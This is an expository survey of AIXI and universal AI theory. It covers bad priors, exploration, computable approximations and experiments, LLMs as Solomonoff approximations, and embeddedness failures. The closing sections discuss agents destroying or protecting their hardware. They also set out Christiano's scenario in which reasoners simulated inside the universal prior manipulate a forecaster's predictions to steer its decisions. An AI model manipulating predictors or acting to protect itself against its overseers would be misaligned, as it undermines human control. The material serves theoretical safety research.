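- *Staying* is worth whatever ξ expects from the dogma, because ν and ξ agree about it.
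- *Leaving* is worth 0 if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its value is at most (10/11) × 0 + (1/11) × 1, or about 0.091.

The agent therefore stays whenever staying is worth more than 0.1. In general, leaving is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), so choosing a smaller ε makes the agent more obedient. If the bridge gives a reward of 0.11 and the tunnel gives 1, the agent can stay on the bridge for its whole life while predicting very accurately what happens there.

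This machine can run any program written for the ordinary machine if a short prefix is added. Leike and Hutter give the prefix a length of log₂(1/ε) bits, rounded up. For ε = 0.1 that is four bits, which would make little difference to a forecaster's predictions.

In one of their examples, the agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, but the guesses the dogma prescribes are right only for every third bit. AIXI then earns an average of 1/3 per bit, less than it would by tossing a coin. An agent that looks just one step ahead escapes this dogma. Once it can tell that the next prescribed guess is wrong, it expects almost no reward from obeying at that step, so it loses almost nothing by disobeying. An agent that looks further ahead keeps obeying because it also counts the reward from later correct guesses.

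AIXI*tl*, the bounded version that follows only programs with proven claims about their value, has a further weakness. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a machine that, before each output, spends some time searching for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. If it found one, it would output an impossibly high claim of value. Assuming that the axioms are consistent, it never finds one, and it gives the same output as an ordinary machine for every program. But Kurt Gödel showed that these axioms cannot prove their own consistency. An AIXI*tl* that relies on them therefore cannot verify any program's claim on this machine and has no program to follow, even though no prefix has been added.

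### Every policy can come out on top

The dogmatic prior also undermines the Legg–Hutter score, which is highest for AIXI when both use the same machine. A small enough ε makes AIXI follow a given computable policy until the remaining rewards hardly count, so its value in every environment can be brought arbitrarily close to that policy's value. Since the policy can be a terrible one, AIXI using one machine can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score when the score uses another.

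One can also keep AIXI the same and change the machine that determines the score. Suppose that AIXI's first action is "up", and that the new machine gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which starting with "up" leads to a reward of 0 for ever and any other start leads to a reward of 1 for ever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that for every computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can.

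AIXI's other general guarantee was Pareto optimality. It does not depend on the machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival did at least as well as a policy π in every environment and better in some, the two would have to act differently after some shared history. Some environment reproduces that history and then gives reward 1 for ever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 for ever if it takes any other. The rival does worse than π there, so it does not dominate π. A program for this environment needs to store only one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if π is not.

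### What the theory leaves open

Determining AIXI's action after every history requires fixing the universal machine, the discount function and a rule for breaking ties. Occam's razor settles none of these choices. It requires shorter programs to have more weight, which is as true on the dogmatic machine as on any other. On every machine, however, AIXI comes to predict the consequences of its own policy correctly.

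Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of universal machine. Their theorems about bad priors show that AIXI behaves badly on some universal machine, which refutes any claim that it acts well on all of them. The theorems do not show that AIXI would act badly on a machine that runs Python, or on one of the small machines that textbooks describe. If we could say which machines are reasonable, the bad priors might turn out to be curiosities.

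One proposal is to fix a reference machine and accept another machine only if each can imitate the other with a short program. This would exclude a dogma that takes a million bits to state, but not "always take the bridge", which is a short policy. The dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary one with a four-bit prefix, and the ordinary one can imitate the dogmatic one with little more than a description of an ordinary machine, the policy and ε. Leike and Hutter's more basic objection is that someone still has to choose the reference machine.

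Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), tried to do without a reference machine. His idea was that unnatural machines are the ones that are hard to imitate. His first example is a machine that prints one particular string of a million coin tosses when its program begins with 0, and otherwise behaves like a natural machine. This machine needs one extra bit to imitate the natural machine, but the natural machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate this one.

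To make this exact, Müller considered a random walk among universal machines. After a machine reads one random bit, it treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, and the walk moves to that machine if it is universal. The long-run share of time the walk spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is, but Müller proved that no such shares exist. There is an endless series of machines, each leading to the next with a probability that rises quickly towards 1, so the walk can follow the series forever and never return.

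The walk does settle for some smaller sets of machines. But if a fixed computable rule renames the outputs of every machine in such a set, the renamed machines imitate one another exactly as the originals did, so the method gives no reason to prefer either set. Müller expects this ambiguity to defeat any other method too. It matters more to an agent than to a forecaster, because an agent's percepts include rewards. A renaming that swaps rewards of 0 and 1 turns every environment with high rewards into one with low rewards, without changing the length of its program.

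### Agents that explore more

If no machine is privileged, the alternative is to change how the agent acts. An optimistic agent follows whichever explanation predicts the most reward, among those that still fit its observations. If the reward doesn't arrive, the agent discards that explanation. Given two buttons, it immediately presses the one that might give more reward, even if the explanation predicting that reward is many bits longer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* credits Sunehag and Hutter with showing that an optimistic agent can be asymptotically optimal. The agent has to limit how many explanations it considers at a time, because some computable explanation always predicts the maximum reward. It will also walk into danger if one of the explanations it is considering predicts a large enough reward there.

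A knowledge-seeking agent ignores reward and tries to learn as much as possible about its environment. Lattimore's 2013 BayesExp combines such an agent with AIXI. It maximises expected reward until the information it could expect to gain by exploring exceeds a threshold, then explores for the length of its horizon. If the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal on every machine. But Leike and Hutter find its exploration excessive, because it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

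Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for comparing treatments, makes an agent explore as a side effect of choosing explanations at random. The agent draws one explanation with probability equal to its current weight, follows the best policy for that explanation for a while, and then draws again. An explanation that predicts too much reward loses weight when the agent follows it and earns less, while one that predicts too little loses weight when the agent draws a better explanation and earns more. The agent draws a surviving explanation with a weight of 1/4,096 about once in every 4,096 draws, whereas AIXI may never act on it.

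*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best attainable value shrinks to zero in every environment of the class, for any discount function. If the environment lets the agent recover from mistakes and the discount function meets some conditions, the agent's average reward per step approaches the best attainable.

The thesis also gives an example of how much reward this can lose. In a row of 1,001 levers, the first always gives a reward of 0.999, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give 0. The agent doesn't know which of the others gives 1. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that maximises expected reward pulls the first lever every time and loses a total of 1 compared with perfect knowledge. Thompson sampling tries about half of the other levers before finding the best one and loses about 500.

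Asymptotic optimality is a questionable goal. It compares the agent with the best it could do from its present situation, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal, because no action would help. It also ignores how the agent performs over any finite number of steps. Worst of all, an agent that must eventually do well everywhere has to test every trap, since there might be a reward inside. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes, using a formulation from the philosopher Toby Ord, that where mistakes can be permanent, an agent either falls into a trap or fails to be asymptotically optimal.

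### Caution as knowledge

A defender of AIXI can therefore reply that its reluctance to explore is a virtue. Any universal prior favours some hypotheses from the start, because the choice of language determines which ones have short descriptions. If the prior gives high weight to there being a cliff ahead, the agent should not step forward to check. On this view, an agent with the dogmatic prior is responding sensibly to a false warning that someone built into it.

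This is a good answer to the demand that AIXI succeed everywhere, since no agent can avoid every cliff and visit every treasure. It does not help the agent on the bridge, which has the same evidence whether its warning about the tunnel is true or false. The reply also makes AIXI's good behaviour depend on whoever chose the machine, and that person cannot work out which warnings to include from a preference for short programs.

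Someone else can correct a false warning, because AIXI still learns from any history it receives. If a teacher makes the dogmatic agent take the tunnel once, any reward other than 0 refutes the explanation that predicted hell, and ξ regains all the weight. More generally, if a thorough explorer had produced the history, AIXI would then choose almost as well as an agent that knew the true environment. But AIXI cannot explore first and switch later, because it cannot tell when it has explored enough.

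*Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* calls for more theory about such "parenting" of artificial agents. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked why not simply prefer Bayes-optimal agents, which maximise expected reward under their prior, to asymptotically optimal ones. The reply was that Bayes-optimal agents do strike a better balance between learning and staying safe, but not necessarily the right one, because almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior.

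### The problem in recent work

Papers from 2025 and 2026 differ in how far they take these results into account. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) still introduces AIXI as Pareto optimal and self-optimising, although every policy is Pareto optimal and AIXI is self-optimising only in narrower classes of environments. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) states that AIXI eventually behaves optimally if the true environment has a prior weight above zero, a claim Orseau disproved in 2010. The paper also warns that Self-AIXI, a variant that learns partly by predicting its own actions, still has to explore enough.

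Other papers make weaker claims. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, state that a Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities if the explanations it considers include the true one. They guarantee that when such agents interact, each comes to respond nearly as well as it can, judged by its own beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter say that objective guarantees of optimality are difficult to prove for agents this general. Kim and Lee, who introduce AIQI, a universal agent that has no model of its environment, call AIXI optimal only with respect to its prior. Genewein and colleagues point out that an agent can lose reward by exploring too much as well as too little.

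## Since 2011: experiments with computable agents and predictors

No computer can run AIXI, and AIXI*tl*, though computable, is far too slow to test. To build agents that could run on a workstation, researchers kept AIXI's weighted mixture but included fewer explanations in it. These agents do learn, but it is harder to tell whether they learn because they favour simple explanations. To show whether that preference increases reward, an experiment would have to vary its strength, keep the rest of the learner the same, and measure reward as well as prediction quality, but none of the best-known experiments does all three.

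### Trees in place of programs

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009; final version 2011) built the first agent of this kind, MC-AIXI-CTW. The agent writes its history as a string of bits and predicts the next bit with prediction suffix trees. Each tree sorts histories by their latest bits, and may branch on the last bit, then the one before, and so on until it reaches a leaf. The leaf counts the bits that have followed histories of that kind. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is then (1s counted + ½) / (bits counted + 1), a close variant of Laplace's rule.

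To give each tree a starting weight, one walks through it and writes a 1 for every branching and a 0 for every leaf, except leaves at the maximum depth, which need no digit. A code of n digits gives a weight of 2^-n. A single leaf, which ignores the past, has the code 0 and a weight of 1/2. A tree that branches once has the code 100 and a weight of 1/8. A tree that always uses the last three bits has seven branchings and eight leaves, so its code has 15 digits and its weight is 1/32,768.

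A pattern that a short program can describe may need a large tree. "Repeat the bit from ten places back" is a very short program, but a tree must also branch on the nine bits in between, which takes a code of 2,047 digits. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that the agent needs prohibitive amounts of experience wherever good predictions require a large tree, and they did not expect it to cope with real images or sound.

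In return, the mixture is cheap. There are about 210 billion trees of depth six or less, but an algorithm from data compression called context tree weighting (CTW) adds them all up by applying one rule at each node:

P(node) = ½ × (probability of the data under the node's own counts) + ½ × P(left branch) × P(right branch).

A new bit changes only the nodes on one path through the tree, or seven nodes at depth six. The agent used depths of 32 to 96.

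Planning also needed a shortcut. In a grid world with four moves, two possible rewards and 12 steps to look ahead, AIXI's formula covers 8¹², or about 69 billion, possible futures. MC-AIXI-CTW simulates 500 instead. It draws each percept at random from the mixture's predictions and spends more of its simulations on actions that have done well so far.

AIXI's method for deciding when to explore is also intractable unless the agent looks only a few steps ahead, so Veness and colleagues made their agent act at random part of the time instead. In the poker task, 99 per cent of its actions were random at first, and about 36 per cent were still random after 10,000 steps.

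### Eight small tasks and Pacman

Veness and colleagues let the agent learn, then switched off its random actions and averaged its reward over 5,000 steps. The table shows how much experience and planning it needed to play nearly optimally. Reward scales differ between tasks.

| Task | Steps of experience | Planning per action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze, nothing to observe | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
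| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid, nothing to observe | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased player | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

In the tiger task, gold lies behind one door and a tiger behind another. Opening the right door earns a reward of 10, and opening the wrong one brings a penalty of 100. Listening brings a penalty of 1 and gives the tiger's correct location 85 per cent of the time. In the extended version, the agent must sit in a chair to hear the tiger and stand to open a door, and the gold is worth 30. Kuhn poker uses three cards. Against the opponent in this test, no strategy can average more than 1/18 (about 0.056) per round, and the agent reached that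 average after five million steps.

The experiments compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two other learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ. U-Tree groups histories into states and splits a group when a statistical test indicates that its parts lead to different rewards. Active-LZ bases its predictions on the Lempel–Ziv method of file compression. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every task, though Active-LZ could not be run on tic-tac-toe, where it would have had to list every possible percept at each step, and U-Tree completed only 50,000 steps in two days.

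Veness and colleagues attribute part of the result to the simplicity prior, which they say keeps the agent relying on trees that have seen enough data to predict reliably. This explanation is plausible, but the rival agents also planned and explored differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the prior's effect. A comparison with BLHT, an older algorithm, would come closer because BLHT gives trees of a similar kind equal starting weights. However, BLHT also differs in predicting with only the most probable tree, and Veness and colleagues discuss it without testing it.

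They did isolate the planning by replacing the search with a simpler planner that compares first actions and then simulates random play. The learned model and the number of simulations stayed the same. On the extended tiger task, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97. In rock-paper-scissors it fell from 0.25 to 0.20, and on the other six tasks it hardly changed.

The largest test was a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent saw only the nearby walls and a few clues about food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill.

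### Predicting the return instead of the world

Later designs tried to do without the imagined futures. Compress and Control, from 2015, predicts returns directly, but its analysis covers only environments whose full state the agent can see. Self-AIXI, from 2023, learns a model of its own behaviour and rates an action by simulating that model inside its model of the environment. Kim and Lee went further with AIQI, which has no model of the environment.

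1. Fix a number of steps, H, and define the return of an action as the discounted reward over those steps, rounded down to one of M levels.
2. When the H rewards have arrived, write the return into the history beside the action.
3. Do this only at every Nth step, with N at least as large as H. Otherwise the latest returns in the record would depend on rewards that have not come yet.
4. Weigh a list of return-predictors by Bayes' rule, according to how well each predicted the returns written down so far.
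5. Before acting, work out the expected return of each available action and take the best. With a small probability τ, pick an action at random instead.

If the commuter judged each choice by its return, the total reward over five mornings, she would know on Friday what Monday's choice had been worth. She could keep five copies of her diary, each with the returns marked on a different weekday, and consult the copy for the current weekday. Her hypotheses would then have to predict only the return, and could ignore details such as the colour of the cars ahead of her.

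Kim and Lee prove that, under one assumption, AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen ε of the best attainable value, with probability 1. AIXI cannot have this guarantee for every ε, because no deterministic policy can. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, Kim and Lee's conditions allow one random action in 10,000. They also require 10,000 levels of return, an H of 917 steps and an N of 1,307, where N is the number of separate mixtures.

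The theorem holds for any starting weights, whether or not they favour simplicity, as long as the true return-predictor's weight is above zero. The agent explores by taking random actions, whereas AIXI's exploration depends on its prior. These actions carry the usual risk of falling into a trap.

The assumption is that the list of predictors includes the true one. For AIXI, the list only has to include the environment. AIQI's returns also depend on its own later actions, and those depend on the predictions it makes from the list, so the list must include a predictor that is correct about the agent using it. A list of all computable predictors is not enough in general, because a mixture of them is not computable, and an agent that follows the mixture need not be computable either. Kim and Lee instead use a reflective oracle, which can also answer questions about programs that consult it, and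 which answers at random when any definite answer would contradict itself. If the list consists of all predictors that can use the oracle, and the environment requires nothing stronger, then the list includes the true predictor for AIQI.

A further theorem shows that AIQI can fail to learn good play from a bad player's games, where AIXI can succeed. In a two-move game, playing A twice gives a reward of 1, playing A and then something else gives 0, and any other opening gives 0.3. A careless player who opens with A plays it again only 15 per cent of the time, so opening with A earns that player 0.15 on average. AIQI correctly learns from the record of these games that A earned less than the other openings, and therefore avoids it. AIXI models the environment, so it can learn from the same record that playing A twice gives 1. AIQI's guarantee covers only histories that it has produced itself.

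Kim and Lee also compared a computable version, AIQI-CTW, with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, running each eight times. AIQI-CTW had 100,000 steps per run, and its rate of random actions never fell below 1 per cent. MC-AIXI-CTW, which is slower, had 10,000 steps and 200 simulated futures per action, or 40 in the grid. For the same computing time, AIQI-CTW did better on all three tasks. It did so with N equal to H, without the margin that the proof needs. But MC-AIXI-CTW had far fewer steps and simulations than in its original tests, which used five million steps for poker and 5,000 simulated futures per action for rock-paper-scissors. The result shows that AIQI-CTW needs less computation, and Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play when given much more.

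Both agents use CTW with the same weights, so this comparison doesn't show the effect of the prior either. An easy test would be to change the two ½ weights in the CTW rule, the first of which is for stopping at a node and the second for branching further. A split of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, would strengthen the preference for small trees without changing the planning, the exploration or the list of trees. Some preference would remain under any split, because a large tree divides the data among more leaves and the agent has to learn each leaf's probability from the beginning. Neither Veness and colleagues nor Kim and Lee report such a test.

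### Turning the preference for simplicity up and down

One experiment on prediction comes close. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied neural networks that learn Boolean functions of seven bits. Such a function gives a 0 or a 1 for each of 128 inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ of them, about 3 × 10³⁸.

Mingard and colleagues set an untrained network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. As a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, they measured each function's complexity by how far a Lempel–Ziv method could compress its list of 128 outputs. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, although nobody had designed the network to favour simple functions.

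Other researchers had found the same preference for simple functions, but they could not change it much, so something else about the networks might have explained their success. Mingard and colleagues were able to weaken the preference in networks with a particular type of unit (tanh) by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. They compared a narrow setting, 1, with a wide one, 8, in networks of the same size and design. Each network trained on 64 of the inputs until it got them all right, and then had to predict the other 64. Since 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training data perfectly, the network's accuracy on the other 64 inputs depends on which of these functions it learns.

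The networks with the weaker bias toward simple functions made significantly more errors on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

Even with the weaker preference at the wide setting, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. That was not enough to outweigh the number of complex functions, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity gets a similar share of the total probability. If it falls more slowly, complex functions together get most of the probability because there are so many more of them. This is an argument for making the weights fall as steeply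 as Solomonoff's do, as well as for favouring simplicity.

Mingard and colleagues also tried discarding every function above a certain complexity. The best limit was the complexity of the target function, which a learner does not normally know. With a lower limit, the networks usually could not fit the training data. As the limit rose above the target's complexity, the random learner's errors grew steadily, but those of the network with the strong preference for simple functions barely changed, which suggests that a learner with a strong enough preference does not need to exclude complex functions.

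A wider range of initial parameters might also disturb training. To check, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the untrained network's probability for each level of complexity by how well functions of that level fit the data on average. The product reproduced the main trends in what the trained networks learned, so the change in preference probably accounts for most of the difference. Mingard and colleagues point out that all these learners would do equally badly on average over all 2¹²⁸ functions, so the benefit still depends on the targets. The networks also took no actions and received no reward.

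Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, compared two ways of weighting the same hypotheses. They used Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver infers from a few examples how one small coloured grid turns into another. The language model GPT-4 proposed six rules for each puzzle. One method multiplied a rule's simplicity, based on the length of its text, by the fraction of cells it got right. The other gave all six rules equal starting weights and updated them with Bayes' theorem. Barber and colleagues report that the first method spread probability more evenly across the rules, while the second often concentrated it on one rule that might be flawed.

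The difference probably comes from how each method measures fit, not from simplicity. Suppose one rule gets 95 of 100 training cells right and another gets 90. The first method's measure of fit favours the better rule by a factor of 1.06. The second method's favours it by a factor of about 3.5 billion, with ten colours and an assumed error rate of 10 per cent. The two methods would therefore differ greatly even if all six rules were equally long. The simplicity score also gives the longest rule a weight of exactly zero, however well it fits, which violates Epicurus's maxim.

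### Networks trained on random programs

Solomonoff's M is hard to compute but easy to sample by feeding coin tosses to a universal machine and recording its output. A network that learns to predict such output with the lowest possible log loss must predict as M does. For *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and stopped each after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output. They then trained networks of five designs and three sizes, each on 64 million sequences.

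Larger networks generally predicted better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. All the networks had a lower log loss than a limit calculated from the length of the program that generated each sequence. That limit is loose, but the networks beat it without ever being given the programs.

The skills carried over somewhat to other tasks. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks such as reversing a string. A large Transformer trained directly on data from random suffix trees made almost the same predictions as CTW, the optimal predictor for that data. It had evidently learned to weigh many trees at once without being programmed to. But the Transformers failed on test sequences four times as long as those in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues do not claim that their networks are universal.

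Grau-Moya and colleagues compared neural networks of different designs and sizes, and different sources of data, but not different weightings of the same programs. One of their theorems suggests that many weightings count as "simplicity weighting". Almost any computable way of drawing programs, not just fair coin tosses, gives a universal prior, provided that every program remains possible and no single endless program has a positive probability. That prior is the ordinary length-based one for some other universal machine. They used this freedom to get 137 times as many interesting programs from their language.

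### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Language models learn by predicting the next word or word fragment, and they pick up new tasks from a few examples in a prompt. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that one could see this as a sign that the models roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Wan and Mei (2025) offer a proof in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*.

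They turn the model into a program that prints a given text. The program consists of the model's parameters, a compressed version of the text that the model can decode, the number of decoding steps, and a random seed for continuing the text. The sum of 2^(−length) over all seeds cannot exceed M, because M counts these programs along with others. The better the model predicts the text, the shorter the compressed version and the closer the sum comes to M.

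A billion parameters at 16 bits each would add 16 billion bits to every program and make the sum vanishingly small. Wan and Mei avoid this by building the trained model into the universal machine, so that its length no longer counts. The invariance theorem permits this, but the model is then simple by definition. The same construction would work for any computable predictor, however poor, and the sum would approach M on that predictor's own machine as the predictor's log loss fell. Sterkenburg's objection to the word "approximation" applies here in full. In an experiment that varied the examples but not the weight of any explanation, Wan and Mei also found that examples a model classifies with low confidence improve its classification of texts more than examples it classifies with high confidence.

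*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) treats the shortest program as a reasonable approximation to the sum over all programs, because it usually contributes most of that sum. This may give a fair estimate of M, but Hutter's work on monotone complexity showed that it can still lead to poor predictions. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) disputes that language models approximate Solomonoff induction.

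*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) bounds the extra error of a trained network that comes close to the universal mixture. Suppose the network's total log loss exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits, on average over sequences drawn from the mixture. Then the extra squared error, averaged over environments by prior weight, is at most η ln 2. In a single environment of weight w, it can be as large as η/w, up to a constant factor.

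Their proof puts the errors where they hardly affect the average. If the mixture gives an opening a probability of 2⁻²⁰, and the network predicts "50–50" for the next 10,485 bits whenever that opening occurs, the average log loss rises by no more than 0.01 bits. But in an environment that always begins this way and continues by a fixed rule, the network's squared errors add up to more than 5,200. If that environment has a complexity of 20 bits, the exact mixture's total would be less than 14.

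The exact mixture's error bound grows in proportion to the length of the true explanation, while the approximate predictor's bound can double with each additional bit. The mixture's bound differs in the same way from that of forecasters who rely on a single explanation. An approximation can therefore do well on average and still fail badly in complex environments that the exact mixture would have learned.

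Li and Teng propose giving the neglected environments a larger share of the training data. If a family of tasks makes up a tenth of the training, its bound depends on that share rather than on how rare the family was under the original prior. Someone has to choose the family, just as someone had to choose the universal machine. The choice of machine also matters more when the predictor is only approximate. If program lengths on two machines differ by up to c bits and a network is trained on one machine's prior but tested on the other's, the η in its guarantee is multiplied by 4ᶜ, which is about a million for a difference of ten bits.

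## Simple explanations that mislead the agent about itself or its reward

Li and Teng's bound concerns a network that falls short of the universal mixture. Other critics argue that even the exact mixture can mislead an agent. In their examples, a short explanation fits every percept so far but leads to bad choices because it is wrong about something the agent has not yet encountered, such as what happens when its hardware breaks.

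### An agent outside its own world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can directly alter her brain. AIXI's definition similarly assumes that its policy keeps choosing actions whatever happens in the environment. Because AIXI is not computable, none of its explanations can contain the machine that works out its choices.

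*The Problem with AIXI* (2014), a dialogue between a critic and a defender of the theory, considers whether a robot running an approximation of AIXI would drop an anvil on its own processor to see what happens. Every percept the robot has had so far was followed by another. An explanation in which percepts stop when the anvil lands, or become endless zeros, must include that exception, so it is longer than one in which percepts continue much as before. The defender points out that a good predictor would continue the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 with 2 and then zeros. The critic answers that the experiences leading up to a fatal accident rarely follow such a clear pattern. People expect to die because they have seen others die and think of themselves as similar. AIXI can predict other people's deaths as well as anyone, but it has no reason to expect the same for itself.

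The argument's weak step is inferring that AIXI will risk death because it thinks death unlikely. Suppose the explanation in which the anvil is fatal is 20 bits longer than its rival, so AIXI gives it about a millionth of the weight, and that AIXI would gain 0.01 by dropping the anvil if it survived. If AIXI earns 0.5 per step and has n steps left, it leaves the anvil alone once 0.5n exceeds 0.01 × 2²⁰, which happens at about 21,000 steps. But other far-fetched explanations predict a large reward for dropping the anvil, and they aren't guaranteed to be longer than the fatal one. The example therefore shows only that AIXI's survival may depend on the relative lengths of explanations it has never tested, not that AIXI would destroy itself.

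AIXI normally treats the actions in its history as given. Cole Wyeth has proposed a repair in which the agent instead uses its percepts to recalculate what it would have chosen at each past step. Engineers then tamper with its hardware in harmless ways, for example by holding a magnet near a chip so that the left arm moves when the agent would have moved the right. The best explanation is that magnets near that chip change what the agent's body does. The same physics implies that dropping an anvil on the chip would permanently change what the body does. The agent still doesn't believe that the chip computes its choices, but it now has a reason to protect the chip. Wyeth does not claim that this solves everything, and an approximate agent given more computing power might mistake its earlier, worse choices for tampering.

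### Actions that seem to do nothing

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected something stranger than recklessness. Christiano (2011), in *AIXI and Existential Despair*, imagines an AIXI-like agent on a computer in an indestructible box. One wire brings percepts in and another carries actions out. Physical law governs everything, including the computer, and the agent has worked out the laws. Two explanations fit its history:

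- *Control.* The world follows physical law, except that the agent's actions set the signal on the output wire.
- *No control.* The world follows physical law and the agent's actions go nowhere. The signal matches them anyway, because the physics already includes the computer that produces them.

The no-control explanation is shorter because it doesn't have to specify where the actions enter the world. Christiano puts the difference at about 10,000 bits, which gives the shorter explanation about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the weight.

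If the agent has no control, every action has the same value, so the no-control explanation doesn't affect which action it chooses. The control explanation doesn't settle the choice either, because many explanations lie between the two in length. In one of them, the actions do nothing unless the agent outputs a particular 19-bit string, which brings a large reward. If that clause adds 50 bits to the no-control explanation, the result still outweighs control by a factor of 2⁹⁹⁵⁰. The agent would try the string, get nothing, and turn to the next strange explanation, and there are more of these than it could ever test.

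Wyeth replies in a comment on the essay that AIXI's actions are given as an input, so no explanation has to predict them. He adds that explanations in which actions make no difference should cancel out of the calculation.

This doesn't fully answer Christiano's scenario. The no-control explanation doesn't need extra bits for the actions either, because they follow from physics it already includes. Christiano also grants that the no-control explanation cancels out, and he worries instead about the strange explanations in between. Another commenter suggests that these cancel too, since each has a mirror image with a penalty in place of the reward. But with a gap of thousands of bits, even a tiny mismatch between a pair would outweigh the control explanation.

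The free input does help if no program can compute the agent's choices, as is the case for AIXI itself. The no-control explanation can then only assign probabilities to those choices. If it models each binary action as a coin toss, it loses half its weight every time the agent observes the effect of an action, and its lead is gone after 10,000 such actions. The strange explanations that model the actions in the same way also lose their lead.

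An agent on a real computer is computable, so in principle this defence doesn't apply to it. Christiano allows that the defence might still work in practice, because the agent can't simulate itself and so can check the control explanation at almost every step but the no-control explanation at only a few. He thinks it is fragile to rely on an agent failing to realise something, particularly when the agent may be able to observe its own hardware.

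### Predicting one's own actions

Christiano's argument applies more directly to an agent that uses Solomonoff's M to predict its actions and percepts as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. It plans as AIXI does, but an explanation gains weight when it predicts the agent's own actions well, so those actions count as evidence about the environment.

Wyeth and Hutter test the joint mixture on one of the simplest possible environments, in which the agent picks 0 or 1 and receives its choice back as the reward. AIXI's mixture ξ learns this rule whatever the agent does, because the explanation "the reward copies the action" starts with a fixed positive weight and never makes a mistake. They prove that the joint mixture has no such guarantee. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability it gives to the correct rewards, taken together, falls to zero. The proof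 adapts the sequence of repeated bits that also limits how well one can compute M's predictions.

The leak in M makes the failure possible. Rescaling M's predictions to sum to 1 lets the joint mixture learn every deterministic environment that keeps returning percepts, whatever the sequence of actions. Whether anything similar holds for noisy environments is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does.

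Wyeth and Hutter also assume that an adversary chooses the harmful sequence of actions, because the process that selects actions lies outside the agent's own list of explanations. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence, and they leave open whether it would behave well when choosing its own actions. Their theorem is thus a precise version of one common complaint about a close relative of AIXI. It doesn't cover the anvil problem or apply to the original AIXI.

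They prefer a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, the device that Kim and Lee needed for AIQI. Its explanations can include agents like itself, so its own behaviour is now among them. But it still has unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to upgrade its hardware.

A preference for simplicity can also help an agent that predicts its own actions. If the agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to write down, describing a world with two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 bits for the pair, while two unrelated agents of that size take about 2,000. A simplicity prior therefore favours worlds whose inhabitants resemble the agent, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent always expects some overlap between its own policy and the environment. They apply this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other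 does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Against an exact copy, their agent takes its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, and so earns more than it would if both defected. Against a player who only looks similar, the same reasoning could lead the agent to cooperate with a defector and earn much less.

### Reasoners inside short programs

Christiano's 2016 blog post *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* raises a different worry. The universal prior penalises a program's length but not its running time, so a short program can simulate a universe with simple physics until intelligent life evolves in it. The inhabitants might discover that their universe is simple and infer that forecasters elsewhere who use the universal prior give weight to its output. If the inhabitants could control some of that output, they could match a forecaster's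 observations for years and then, just before an important decision, output whatever would lead to the choice they prefer.

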